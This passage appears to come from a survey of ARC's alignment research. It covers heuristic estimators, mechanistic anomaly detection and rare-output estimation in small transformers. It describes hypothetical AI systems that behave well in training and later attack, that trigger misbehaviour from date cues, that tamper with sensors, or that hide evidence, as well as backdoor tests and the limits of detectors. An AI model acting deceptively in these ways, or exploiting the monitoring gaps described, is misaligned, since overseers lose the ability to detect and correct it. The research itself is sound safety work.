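where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. With m = 0 and s = 1, this is the 0.399 from the two neurons. Covariances between two ReLU outputs generally need numerical approximation, which Wu accepts because each calculation involves only two variables.

In the two-neuron example, the projection preserves the means and covariance but loses the fact that the outputs are never negative. After the ReLU, each output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, and their covariance is −0.159. If the next layer adds them, the estimator gives the exact mean and variance of the sum, 0.798 and 0.363. But the sum of ReLU(X) and ReLU(−X) is the absolute value of X, which is never negative, while a Gaussian with that mean and variance is negative about 9% of the time. If a later neuron computed ReLU of minus this sum, its estimated average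 would be 0.026, but its true average would be 0.

A richer family of distributions could keep more of the shape but would take more computation. This scheme has no separate π to hold the arguments. Wu suggests that the choice of simpler description may play the same role, because it determines which facts about the activations the estimator keeps. He treats a universal G as an aspiration and studies estimators built for particular problems.

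### What a good estimator should satisfy

Particular methods may work well without showing what makes an estimate reasonable in general. Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties. The estimate of a constant should be that constant. Estimates should also be linear:

G(aX + bY | π) = a G(X | π) + b G(Y | π)

A proof that X is at least 0 should convert into an argument that keeps the estimate for X at 0 or above, regardless of the other arguments. Irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering arguments. If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate for XY should be the product of the estimates for X and Y.

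Linearity alone rules out some natural estimators, such as one that finds the tightest provable bounds on a quantity and returns their midpoint. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The estimator returns 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products is 1 and the rest are 0, so they add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2.

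Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they deliberately left out a seventh, that each new argument should improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the first estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who chose arguments to mislead would usually succeed, which would be a serious weakness if the arguments came from an untrusted source.

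### Unpredictable errors

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* tries to add a more demanding property, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Probability theory has a similar rule, the law of iterated expectations. A forecaster who expects tomorrow's data to raise her estimate should raise it today, so her best guess of her future estimate is always her present one. For an estimator the rule becomes

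G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

where Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is part of that set. In the square root example, the estimate after seeing only the digit of √101 is 90.5. The rule says that 90.5 should also be the estimate, at that stage, of what G will return once it has the digit of √102 as well. (It turns out to be 90, but nothing in the first argument indicates a fall.) A companion rule, error orthogonality, says that no estimate based on some of the arguments should help to predict the error of an estimate based on all of them.

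Both rules are hard to use in the search for G. A program could satisfy the first by treating expressions of this form as a special case and returning the required answer. The rules also concern G's estimates of its own output, so they give little guidance on what it should return for a simple sum or product.

ARC's researchers therefore tried a version that refers to actual errors. They called an estimator accurate with respect to a predictor X if, over some distribution of problems,

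average of (Y − G(Y | π)) × X = 0

An estimate is accurate with respect to X if adding a multiple of X would not improve it. Suppose each problem is to estimate 2c₁ + 3c₂, with c₁ and c₂ drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The estimate 3c₂ has an error of 2c₁. This error averages 0, but its product with c₁ averages 2, so 3c₂ is not accurate with respect to c₁, and adding 2c₁ improves it. Linear regression always finds a combination of predictors that is accurate with respect to each of them, so it looked like a way to merge different arguments.

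They rejected accuracy after trying it on two problems. The first was the average product of several related Gaussian variables with mean 0. For four variables, this is

σ₁₂σ₃₄ + σ₁₃σ₂₄ + σ₁₄σ₂₃

where σ₁₂ is the covariance of the first two, and there is one term for each way of sorting the variables into pairs. Twenty variables give more than 650 million terms. Shortcuts exist for adding up some very large groups of terms, so each argument could supply the total for one group. But the regression weights for merging two overlapping groups are sometimes so hard to compute that an efficient method would also solve 3SAT, a logic problem for which nobody has an efficient method. The obvious ways of approximating the weights by sampling can need exponentially many samples. ARC's researchers suspect that no efficient and accurate merge exists, but have not proved it.

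The second problem casts doubt on whether accuracy is even desirable. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all products that take one number from each row and each column. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. One can estimate it from the row totals, from the column totals or from the total of the whole table. If the entries of 2×2 tables come from a standard Gaussian, regression merges the three estimates as

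0.8 × row estimate + 0.8 × column estimate − 0.4 × whole-table estimate

The table with rows (4, 0) and (0, 0) has permanent 0. Its row and column estimates are both 0 and its whole-table estimate is 2, so the merged estimate is −0.8, although a table without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. A different formula, the row estimate times the column estimate divided by the whole-table estimate, gives the right answer here and is never negative for such tables. That formula also follows from presuming independence, but it is not accurate over any natural distribution of tables. It is hard to defend a definition of good estimation that accepts the regression but excludes this formula. How to formalise unpredictable errors remains an open question.

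### The no-coincidence principle

Even a perfect estimator would need arguments to work with, and some networks may behave in surprising ways for no reason anyone could write down. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that when an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Christiano and colleagues give an example from 1853, when Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians later found a heuristic explanation for this pattern, though the pattern still has no proof. Christiano and colleagues expect nearly every such regularity to have a heuristic explanation.

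ARC has a version of this principle for computation, which Eric Neyman set out in 2025. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) restates it for random reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs look random, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so around 1,000 of them should. The chance that none does is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴.

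The conjecture is that there is an efficient program V(C, π) that checks an explanation π of a circuit C. V must accept some explanation for every circuit with the surprising property, and must reject every explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. This is much weaker than requiring a proof. Because the property is so rare, V can wrongly accept almost 1% of random circuits, so an explanation only has to identify some unusual structure that every circuit with the property shares.

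Dunbar and Aaronson think that if the conjecture is false, we should expect inscrutable circuits inside real AI models. If it is true, rare behaviour leaves structure that is detectable in principle, though this would not make explanations easy to find. Wu makes the same point about G, which could use arguments efficiently even if good ones were very hard to discover.

Dunbar and Aaronson's contribution is to look for neural networks that could replace the circuits in the conjecture. The conjecture needs a baseline in which different inputs give nearly independent outputs, because otherwise the property it treats as surprising might not be surprising. They studied very wide networks with random weights, scaled to keep the size of the activations steady, and tracked how the correlation between two inputs changes from layer to layer.

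With ReLU, two inputs that start with a correlation of 0 reach 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and they approach 1 as the network gets deeper. The correlation grows because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the activations for any two inputs share a positive average, 0.399. If each neuron subtracts 0.399 from its output, uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated, and the correlation between most other pairs shrinks towards 0. Dunbar and Aaronson show that this happens for a nonlinear function exactly when its average output for a standard Gaussian input is 0, as it is for tanh.

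One proposed test case for the conjecture is a neural network with random weights, where the surprising property is that no input in a given set makes every output negative. This brings the conjecture closer to neural networks but does not prove it for them. The derivation drops terms that are small in wide networks, and for most functions the width has to grow exponentially with depth. People also want explanations of trained networks, whose weights are not random.

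### Vaintrob's criticism

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, left thinking that its programme conflated two claims. He accepted the modest one, that many quantities behave as if they were independent after accounting for a few obvious relations. But he saw no reason to believe the ambitious one, that a single formal language could contain both statistical reasoning and proof.

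Vaintrob's example was the share of whole numbers divisible by both 4 and 6. A quarter are divisible by 4 and a sixth by 6, so independence predicts 1/24, but the true share is 1/12. The conditions aren't independent because both kinds of number are even. Half of all numbers are even, and among those, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, which gives 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12. But showing that the two conditions are independent among even numbers requires proving that a number is divisible by both exactly when it is divisible by 12, and that gives the answer without any statistics. So the calculation only looks like a statistical argument corrected by a logical one. Vaintrob thought twin primes were a similar accident, where statistics and logic happen to apply to the same problem. He pointed out that DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, but that doesn't mean there is a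 theory combining the two fields.

Vaintrob changed his mind after a conversation with Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle. Suppose a circuit with 20 input bits and 5 output bits never outputs 00000. For a random function, the chance of this is about e⁻³³⁰⁰⁰. But if the last output bit depends on only three input bits, which have eight possible settings, the chance that it is always 1, ruling out 00000, is 1/2⁸, or 1 in 256. Together, a structural fact about the circuit and a statistical estimate make the behaviour far less surprising. In another circuit, the explanation might be a theorem. If part of the circuit checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about primes, then explaining its output requires knowing whether the hypothesis holds in those cases. A full account of why circuits behave surprisingly would need both kinds of reasoning, and Vaintrob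 now considers finding a language for it a worthwhile problem.

He still expects the most general versions to fail, because some truths have no proof and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without the key. He also thinks twin primes are a misleading introduction, and would like ARC to study particular systems and run more experiments. As he understands it, David Matolcsi at ARC has sampled many circuits by brute force and found that simple surprising properties do tend to have explanations. This is encouraging, though circuits small enough for brute force may not represent larger ones.

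ARC's papers answer some of these points, although the most relevant answers came before the criticism. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues accepted that no estimator could become certain of every true statement. They asked only that if a true statement was given a probability of zero, some further argument could raise it, and they knew of no result about unprovable truths that ruled this out. They also offered circuits as a simpler setting than number theory. By 2024 ARC had largely turned from seeking a universal G to modelling the activations of particular networks, which is close to what Vaintrob recommends.

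The cryptographic objection is harder to answer, because an explanation that nobody can find doesn't help someone check a model, even if it exists. The objection matters less for a specific method such as covariance propagation, which researchers can test against sampling on real networks. ARC's matching sampling principle makes that comparison the goal. It is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, an estimator can do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

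## How an explanation of behaviour could reveal a belief

Even a perfect estimate of what a network will output might not show what the network represents as true. ARC proposes to find this out using a form of mechanistic anomaly detection that starts from an explanation of why the model usually produces a certain output.

### Two meanings of "belief"

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* compares the estimate G(Y | π) to a person's subjective expectation, with π as what the person knows. Suppose someone flips a coin with a random bias. An observer who knows only this gives heads a probability of 0.5. One who also knows that the coin lands heads 80% of the time gives 0.8, and one who has seen it land gives 0 or 1. In this sense, an estimator might "believe" with probability 0.98 that the predictor in the vault example will output footage of a diamond.

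That belief is the estimator's and concerns an output, but the owners want to know how the predictor itself represents the room. If a robber has tampered with the camera, a good estimator will still give footage of a diamond a probability near 1, even though the predictor represents the diamond as gone. That estimate is correct, so a more accurate one would not help.

Estimates of outputs can still reveal a good deal. In comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) discusses a chess program that sometimes chooses not to play well. He does not expect an explanation of the program to contain the word "trying", but the explanation has to capture whatever makes trying lead to wins, so the estimated chance of winning should fall in games where the program isn't trying. Similarly, one could estimate the chance that an investigation of some incident would find something terribly wrong, and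 expect that estimate to jump when a model starts to seize control.

This works only if the investigation would uncover the problem. If a model can hide all the evidence, the estimate stays low. Christiano says people would then need a way to refer to the causes of what they observe, not only to the observations.

### From an explanation to a flag

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes such a method for the vault (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"). The method starts with situations in which the predicted footage shows a diamond and people have good reason to think the diamond is really there. The footage is too orderly to be an accident, because millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, the views from different camera angles are consistent, and the image stays the same from one moment to the next.

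The method needs an explanation, π, of how the finished weights turn these inputs into this pattern, without reference to training. It is therefore not enough to say that training rewarded accurate predictions and real diamonds look like this. If the predictor simulates physics, π might be that a diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms, so light reflects from it in the same way in every frame.

On a new input x\*, the predictor again outputs footage of a diamond. Let f(x) measure how clearly the footage for input x shows one. The question is then how much of the difference

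f(x\*) − (average of f in training)

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary in training. If those mechanisms account for the output, it passes. If they don't, the method flags the input, and the owners can reject the plan that led to it.

Neyman's short talk *Heuristic Arguments* (2023) describes how the check might work. The explanation picks out features of the activations that account for the model's good performance in training. A feature could be something like the product of three activations. The researcher then uses only these features to predict the model's performance on the new input. The researcher already has the model's output on that input, and makes the prediction to find out whether these features are enough to produce it.

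Neyman sees two weaknesses in simple outlier detection, which checks whether the activations as a whole look unusual. It gives as much importance to directions that hardly affect the model's behaviour as to those that affect it greatly, and it may miss anomalies that are not a linear function of the activations.

In the vault, ordinary footage passes the check because it comes from light reflecting off atoms that have stayed in place. Tampered footage looks the same, but the camera no longer captures that light, so π does not apply. ARC also considers a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The image then stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, not because the atoms stayed in place. Even an atom-for-atom replica should fail the check. The arrangement normally persists because small disturbances cannot dislodge the atoms, but here a huge disturbance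 happened to leave the same arrangement behind. ARC suspects that no one can steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason.

A flag shows that the footage was produced in an unusual way, but not that the diamond is gone. To identify what the predictor believes, Christiano would define the presence of a diamond as the property that causes certain regularities in what people observe. The predictor would then believe the diamond is there when its internal representation of that property is producing the footage. This could avoid a problem with probes, because two mechanisms can differ even if they give the same answer on every labelled example. But it depends entirely on what counts as the same mechanism, and Christiano calls the idea "far from a complete story".

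### Why the explanation must leave out rare mechanisms

A very thorough explanation would fail to separate tampered footage from normal footage. Even if no one tampered with a camera in the training situations, a good predictor gives tampering a small probability. A full explanation of why it predicts footage of diamonds would therefore include tampering as a minor cause, and tampered footage would then have a "normal" explanation.

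ARC's remedy is to choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of training behaviour due to bad mechanisms. A sub-explanation keeps only some of the mechanisms in π, and ARC calls it "plausibly good" if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour in training. For a new input, the method searches for the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of the output. If that sub-explanation fails to account for the output, the method flags the input.

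Suppose that in the training cases where the footage shows a diamond, the cause is an untouched diamond 70% of the time, a cleaner who lifts the diamond and puts it back 29.99% of the time, and tampering 0.01% of the time. The result depends on ε:

| ε | What a sub-explanation may drop | New case: cleaner | New case: tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Nothing | Passes | Passes |
| 0.1% | Tampering | Passes | Flagged |
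| 35% | Tampering and the cleaner | Flagged | Flagged |

So people need a fairly tight upper limit on how often bad mechanisms operate in training, though they don't need to know which mechanisms are bad. This becomes difficult if the good behaviour has many small causes. In ARC's example, ε is one in a billion and a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond on camera. Each of them is as easy to drop from the explanation as tampering is, so the method flags ordinary cases.

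The sub-explanations also have to drop whole mechanisms, the way one drops terms from a sum. If they could exclude individual cases, some sub-explanation would always exclude the new input and still explain the behaviour almost as well, so the method would flag every new input.

### When harmless behaviour is new

In 2023, Mark Xu of ARC and the podcast host Daniel Filan discussed a more deliberate kind of failure, in which a hypothetical AI system checks the date each day, behaves well before day 50 and attacks people from then on. If training covers only the first 40 days, the system never misbehaves in training. But an explanation of its good behaviour has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies, and the method can flag the system before anyone has seen what it will do.

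Matolcsi, who has since left ARC, is less sure that a betrayal would look unusual. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he points out that a power-seeking system may behave well in training because that serves its interests, then attack later for the same reason. Xu's description and Matolcsi's could both be true of one system. Whether the method flags the betrayal as unusual depends on how detailed the explanation is, and nobody has a rule for choosing the level of detail.

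More detail also means more false alarms. For example, a system trained before 2024 has never seen the date 2024, but encountering it is no reason to shut the system down. Xu thinks the problem is manageable if new situations come from the same distribution as the training data. After a million clean examples, a new mechanism should appear in only about one in a million new cases. People could examine each new mechanism and add the harmless ones to an approved list.

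False alarms could be much more common if the world changes after training. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, and the AI system now builds a wall to stop a robber. The diamond stays on camera for a new reason, just as it would after tampering. Matolcsi expects false alarms even when a robber brings a different type of drill, though he admits that the disagreement is hard to settle without an algorithm to test.

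ARC's most developed answer uses two sensors, such as a camera and a scale under the diamond. The goal is to accept any reason for the diamond being there, but only the normal reason for the sensors to report it. Suppose each sensor reports a diamond half the time in training. If the sensors were independent, both would report one 25% of the time, but they do so 50% of the time because a real diamond sets off both. Two false readings at once are so rare that an explanation can ignore them and still account for 99.9% of the behaviour in training.

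On a new input, the method looks for a set of mechanisms that accounts for each sensor's reading separately and meets the 99.9% standard. It then tests whether this set *has to* account for the two readings occurring together. Xu's example is a machine with five levers that each cost a dollar to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, the fourth makes the camera report a diamond, and the fifth makes the scale report one. The cheapest way to get both sensors to report a diamond is to pull the last two levers.

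If the system builds the wall, the diamond is still there because of the wall, so the explanation must include the wall to account for either sensor's reading. It must also include the link from a real diamond to both sensors, because that link accounts for nearly all the agreement between them in training. The explanation therefore accounts for the agreement in this case too, and the plan passes. If the system pulls the last two levers instead, each reading has its own cause. The explanation can leave out the rare case in which two false readings coincide, so it doesn't account for the agreement, and the method flags the plan.

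Filan objected that the two false readings do have a common cause, which is that the system wants people to think the diamond is there. Xu replied that an explanation would have to go through the details of how each sensor was manipulated, but he admitted he found this part confusing.

Matolcsi raises a related difficulty for another of ARC's ideas, which is to detect tampering by removing parts of a plan and checking whether the sensors start to disagree. Half-finished tampering might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault, while half-finished protection would usually just lose the diamond. But if a robber is attacking the cameras and an honest system is defending them, removing half of the defence also makes the cameras disagree, so the honest plan looks like tampering. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet.

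### Where the proposal stands

In late 2022, about a third of ARC's research was on how to use explanations for anomaly detection. By 2026, ARC had mostly set this work aside. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan and says he could not begin to explain how it would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. *MAD Agenda*, an undated plan from outside ARC, more modestly offers some mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.

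"Anomaly" has a clear definition in a simpler case, where people trust a slow model T and train a faster model U to give the same answers. An anomaly is then any input where U's answer differs from T's, and the detector has to find it without running T. Matolcsi doubts that explanations would help much even here. If T plays chess by searching every possible continuation and U picks good moves quickly, they may often choose the same move, but he cannot see which parts of U would correspond to steps in T's search.

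Christiano still believes that explanations will help define training objectives in terms of what causes people's observations, so that a model would gain nothing by faking the observations. He says that ARC has not worked on this much recently because finding explanations at all is probably the harder problem. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

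### Five requirements

Christiano lists three such goals. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the methods to real-world data, and make accurate estimates from the explanations, including where sampling is impractical. Anomaly detection would also require explanations that distinguish different causes of the same output. An experiment could show that a method fails any of these five requirements.

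| Requirement | A result that would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Estimates at least as good as sampling | With the same amount of computation, sampling has a smaller error |
| Validity on trained networks | The method beats sampling on random weights but loses to it after training |
| Affordable explanations | The cost of finding an explanation grows faster than the cost of training the model |
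| Real input data | Estimates are accurate for artificial inputs but not for inputs collected from the world |
| Separation of mechanisms | The method cannot distinguish two known causes of the same output |

If sampling does better for the same cost, the explanation has not yet earned its place in the estimate.

An estimator can often treat random weights as unrelated, but training creates relations between weights, so estimators need a separate test on trained networks. Winer describes a plan to detect these relations as they form and give them to the estimator as advice. Waiting until training is over might be too late, since cryptography could hide how a finished program works. He says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using structure in this way. The plan also has to keep its use of compute manageable, and Christiano says ARC would be prepared to abandon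 a method that scaled worse than training.

### Inputs from the real world

ARC usually states the matching sampling principle for inputs with a known distribution, such as a Gaussian, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of questions people ask a chatbot. As Winer says, no analysis of a network can establish how often people ask for homework help and how often for relationship advice, so someone has to collect examples and count them.

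This seems to conflict with ARC's rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Winer responds by treating the data and the model differently. Training has shaped the model to look good to people and may have shaped it to fool them, so its behaviour on a sample is poor evidence of what it will do on other inputs. Nature has not been shaped this way, so sampling is a reasonable way to learn about the inputs, unless someone has planted misleading data. The estimator would then work out mechanistically what the model does with such inputs.

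Take a single ReLU neuron whose input is Gaussian with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0. With T example inputs, one can run each through the neuron and average the outputs, or use the examples only to estimate the mean and then calculate the average output from the formula for a Gaussian. For large T, the expected squared errors are approximately

averaging the outputs: 0.341 / T

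estimating the mean first: 0.250 / T

Averaging the outputs would need about 36% more examples to be as accurate. The advantage comes from knowing that the inputs are Gaussian, and it disappears if they are not. If the inputs were +1 half the time and −1 the other half, the true average output would be 0.5, but the Gaussian formula would still give about 0.399 however many examples one collected. A test on real data therefore has to check the assumed family of distributions as well as the analysis of the network.

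Training on real data also leaves facts in the weights that have no further explanation. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) gives the example of the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess. A network may simply have tuned a number to match what usually wins games. An explanation has to take some such facts as given, or it will never end. But if it also takes "the model behaves well when people ask it to" as given, it leaves out the behaviour that needed explaining. ARC has no settled way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given. Winer reports that ARC has spent very little time on real data, though in recent months the problem has begun to break up into definite technical questions.

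### Telling causes apart

An estimator could meet the other four requirements and still reveal nothing about what a model believes, so researchers need to test directly whether it separates mechanisms. ARC suggests starting with backdoors, where a researcher trains a model to behave normally on ordinary inputs and to give a particular output when a hidden trigger is present. The researcher gives the detector only ordinary inputs beforehand, and the detector then has to recognise when the trigger has caused the output. The test is harder if the detector's designer has to commit to a method before an opponent chooses the backdoor.

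Language models also offer natural examples of one behaviour with two possible causes. A character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model does not know the answer, or because the model thinks the character doesn't. A model may say that at least one of two claims is true because it accepts the first, or because it accepts the second. Given many examples with one cause, a successful method should detect when a new example has the other. The experiments on quirky models were an early test of this kind, and Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. However, their detectors did not use heuristic explanations, so the results do not directly test ARC's proposal.

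ARC's clearest example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. One pattern, the glider, travels diagonally. Two sensors each report whether a cell is on. In every training example where the second sensor comes on exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed both. A predictor learns to forecast the sensor readings. The method then has to recognise a new case in which two separate gliders happen to produce the same timing. The two cases can't be distinguished from the readings alone, but researchers can check the answer by looking at the grid. ARC expects ordinary training on labelled examples to solve this problem too, so success would be strong evidence for the method only if it had used no labelled examples of the two-glider case.

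## Estimating rare outputs of small transformers

ARC's requirement that an estimate be at least as good as sampling is easiest to test on outputs that a sample would almost never contain. Wu and Hilton ran this test on small trained transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Methods that search for inputs producing a rare output performed better than methods that estimate the output's probability from activations.

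### Failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton call the problem low probability estimation. Given a model M, a precisely defined distribution of inputs D and a yes-no test C of the output, the task is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

when this probability is so small that an affordable sample would probably contain no examples.

Such rare failures matter partly because of scale. A service that answers a billion queries a day would produce a one-in-a-billion failure about once a day. The inputs can also change. People who write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, look for inputs that the training missed, and those inputs stop being rare once people find them.

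ARC is most concerned about a model that behaves well only while it thinks people are testing it. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives an example much like Xu's date-checking system, except that the model works out the date from the documents it reads and misbehaves once it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on old newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice that other details didn't fit. Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers can't predict, such as the name of the president. The resulting distribution may include an article that would convince the model that the year is 2032, even if nobody ever samples it.

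A rough estimate of the probability that a model will act catastrophically might be enough to expose a deceptive one. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that catastrophic actions are too complicated for a harmless model to take by accident. A deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for real deployment and take such an action, so its probability of catastrophe should be far higher than a harmless model's, even if both are tiny.

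### The experiment

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. They replaced the catastrophe with a harmless event, the model outputting a chosen target token such as "tree". The models always output the token with the highest logit, so only the input was random.

Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code ending in a colon, shouted text in capitals, English words, Spanish words, and prompts that pair letters with words beginning with them so that a model can pick up the pattern. Inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long. Each token was drawn independently, so the "English" inputs were common words in random order. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and finalised the methods before trying the other four.

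To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ for each pairing of model and distribution. The exceptions were the two larger models on hexadecimal strings, which had only 159 and 135 such tokens. Even these measured probabilities are uncertain at the bottom of the range, where a token should appear only about four times in 2³² samples.

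Each method could make roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With ordinary sampling, a token with a probability of 10⁻⁷ would appear an average of 65,536 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.007 times. Even the most common targets, with a probability of 10⁻⁵, would appear an average of 0.66 times, so sampling would miss each of them about half the time.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, in which the rare output is more common. Each sampled input x that produces the output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p is the original distribution. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the output's probability under p.

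Suppose a model outputs the target only when two particular positions both contain "!", and each contains it independently one time in 1,000. The true probability is 10⁻⁶. If q puts "!" in each position half the time, a quarter of the samples produce the target. Each of these gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the average over all samples is 10⁻⁶, and a few dozen samples give a reasonable estimate.

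The difficulty is finding a good q. Wu and Hilton's first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), keeps the positions independent and changes how common each token is. It runs a batch of inputs and uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token, at each position, would raise the target's logit. The new probability of a token at position i is proportional to

pᵢ(token) × exp(score / T)

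where the score is the average estimated effect and T controls how strongly the method favours high scores. With T = 1, a score 2 points higher makes a token about 7.4 times more common relative to another. The method draws its next batch from the new distribution, updates the scores and repeats. The final estimate is the average over all 256 batches.

This works badly when tokens matter only in combination. If the target appears whenever the last two tokens are the same, no single token makes it more likely. The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), therefore scores whole inputs, making q(x) proportional to p(x) × exp(target's logit / T). Nobody can sample from q directly, so the method takes a random walk through the possible inputs. At each step it picks a position and uses gradients to propose a replacement token, an idea borrowed from an algorithm that searches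 for jailbreaks. A standard rule then accepts or rejects the change so that, in the long run, the walk visits each input with frequency q(x). The method discards the early steps, which still depend on where the walk started.

Both methods can miss a way of producing the output. In the earlier example, suppose "??" in the same two positions also triggers the target, and is as common as "!!". The true probability is then 2 × 10⁻⁶. But "??" appears only once in about four million draws from q, so an estimate from 65,536 draws will usually be half the true value. Hilton points out that an attacker needs only one working input, while a good estimate has to cover all the ways of producing the output.

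### Activation extrapolation

The other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its activations or logits, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. They don't need to find any input that produces the target.

The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), subtracts the highest logit from the target's logit on each input and treats these differences as Gaussian. If they average −5.2 with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of reaching zero is about 10⁻⁷. Wu and Hilton used a closely related formula with a few fitted constants. The method relies on the differences staying Gaussian far beyond the sampled range. Hilton recalls that when they first modelled the logits as Gaussian, the tails did not fit.

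Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) was a response to that failure. It collects n = 2¹⁶ activations, each a list of 512 numbers, from the end of the network, just before the model turns them into logits. It then whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction and different directions are uncorrelated. Next it looks for the smallest departure from the average whitened activation that would make the model output the target. QLD then splits each activation into a, the part along the direction of this departure, and b, the remainder.

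The method now applies the presumption of independence to a and b, which lets it pair the a from one input with the b from any input. This turns 2¹⁶ real activations into 2³² synthetic ones. For a token with a probability of 10⁻⁷, the expected number that produce the target is about 430 among the synthetic activations and 0.007 among the real ones. For any given b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so a program can sort the values of a once and count how many fall inside each interval, without checking all 4.3 billion pairs.

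Recombining reduces the number of samples needed only if both parts contribute to the target event. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent standard Gaussians, a and b, and an event with probability 10⁻⁹. If the event depends only on a, recombining doesn't help, and about a billion samples are needed. About 32,000 are enough if the event requires a + b to be large, and about 100,000 if it requires a + 2b to be large.

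QLD also depends on a and b being independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose a is a standard Gaussian and b = a² − 1. Their correlation is zero, although a completely determines b. If the model outputs the target when a is above 3 and b is above 8, the true probability is 0.00135, because the first condition guarantees the second. Recombining a and b as if they were independent gives 0.00135 × 0.0027, which is 370 times too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which uses the same task and range of probabilities, also identifies this as a source of bias in QLD.

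### Scoring the estimates

Squared error would be useless here, since guessing zero for every token would give a minute error. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q (here a number, not a distribution):

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high gives p/q = 0.1 and a loss of 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40, while one ten times too low gives p/q = 10 and a loss of 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits a safety test, where underestimates give false reassurance, but Wu and Hilton chose the loss because it is sensitive to small probabilities and rewards honest estimates. They got qualitatively the same results when they scored the methods by the squared error of the logarithms instead.

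Many of the methods' estimates were zero, which would have given an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton replaced each raw estimate x with axᶜ + b before scoring. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and distribution, using the true probabilities of the other target tokens. Someone estimating the chance of a real failure wouldn't have those probabilities, so the reported losses are probably lower than they could expect.

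### The results

The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The constant is the best single guess for all tokens and serves as a proxy for ordinary sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Even the best method, MHIS, was fairly inaccurate. On the largest model, overestimating every probability by a factor of 11 would give the same loss. The equivalent factor is about 23 for QLD and 36 for the constant.

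ITGIS and QLD both got worse as the models grew, while MHIS did not. Wu and Hilton think that combinations of tokens matter more in larger models, which would explain why ITGIS did worse on them. The largest model had only four layers, so these results are weak evidence of how any of the methods would do on a modern model.

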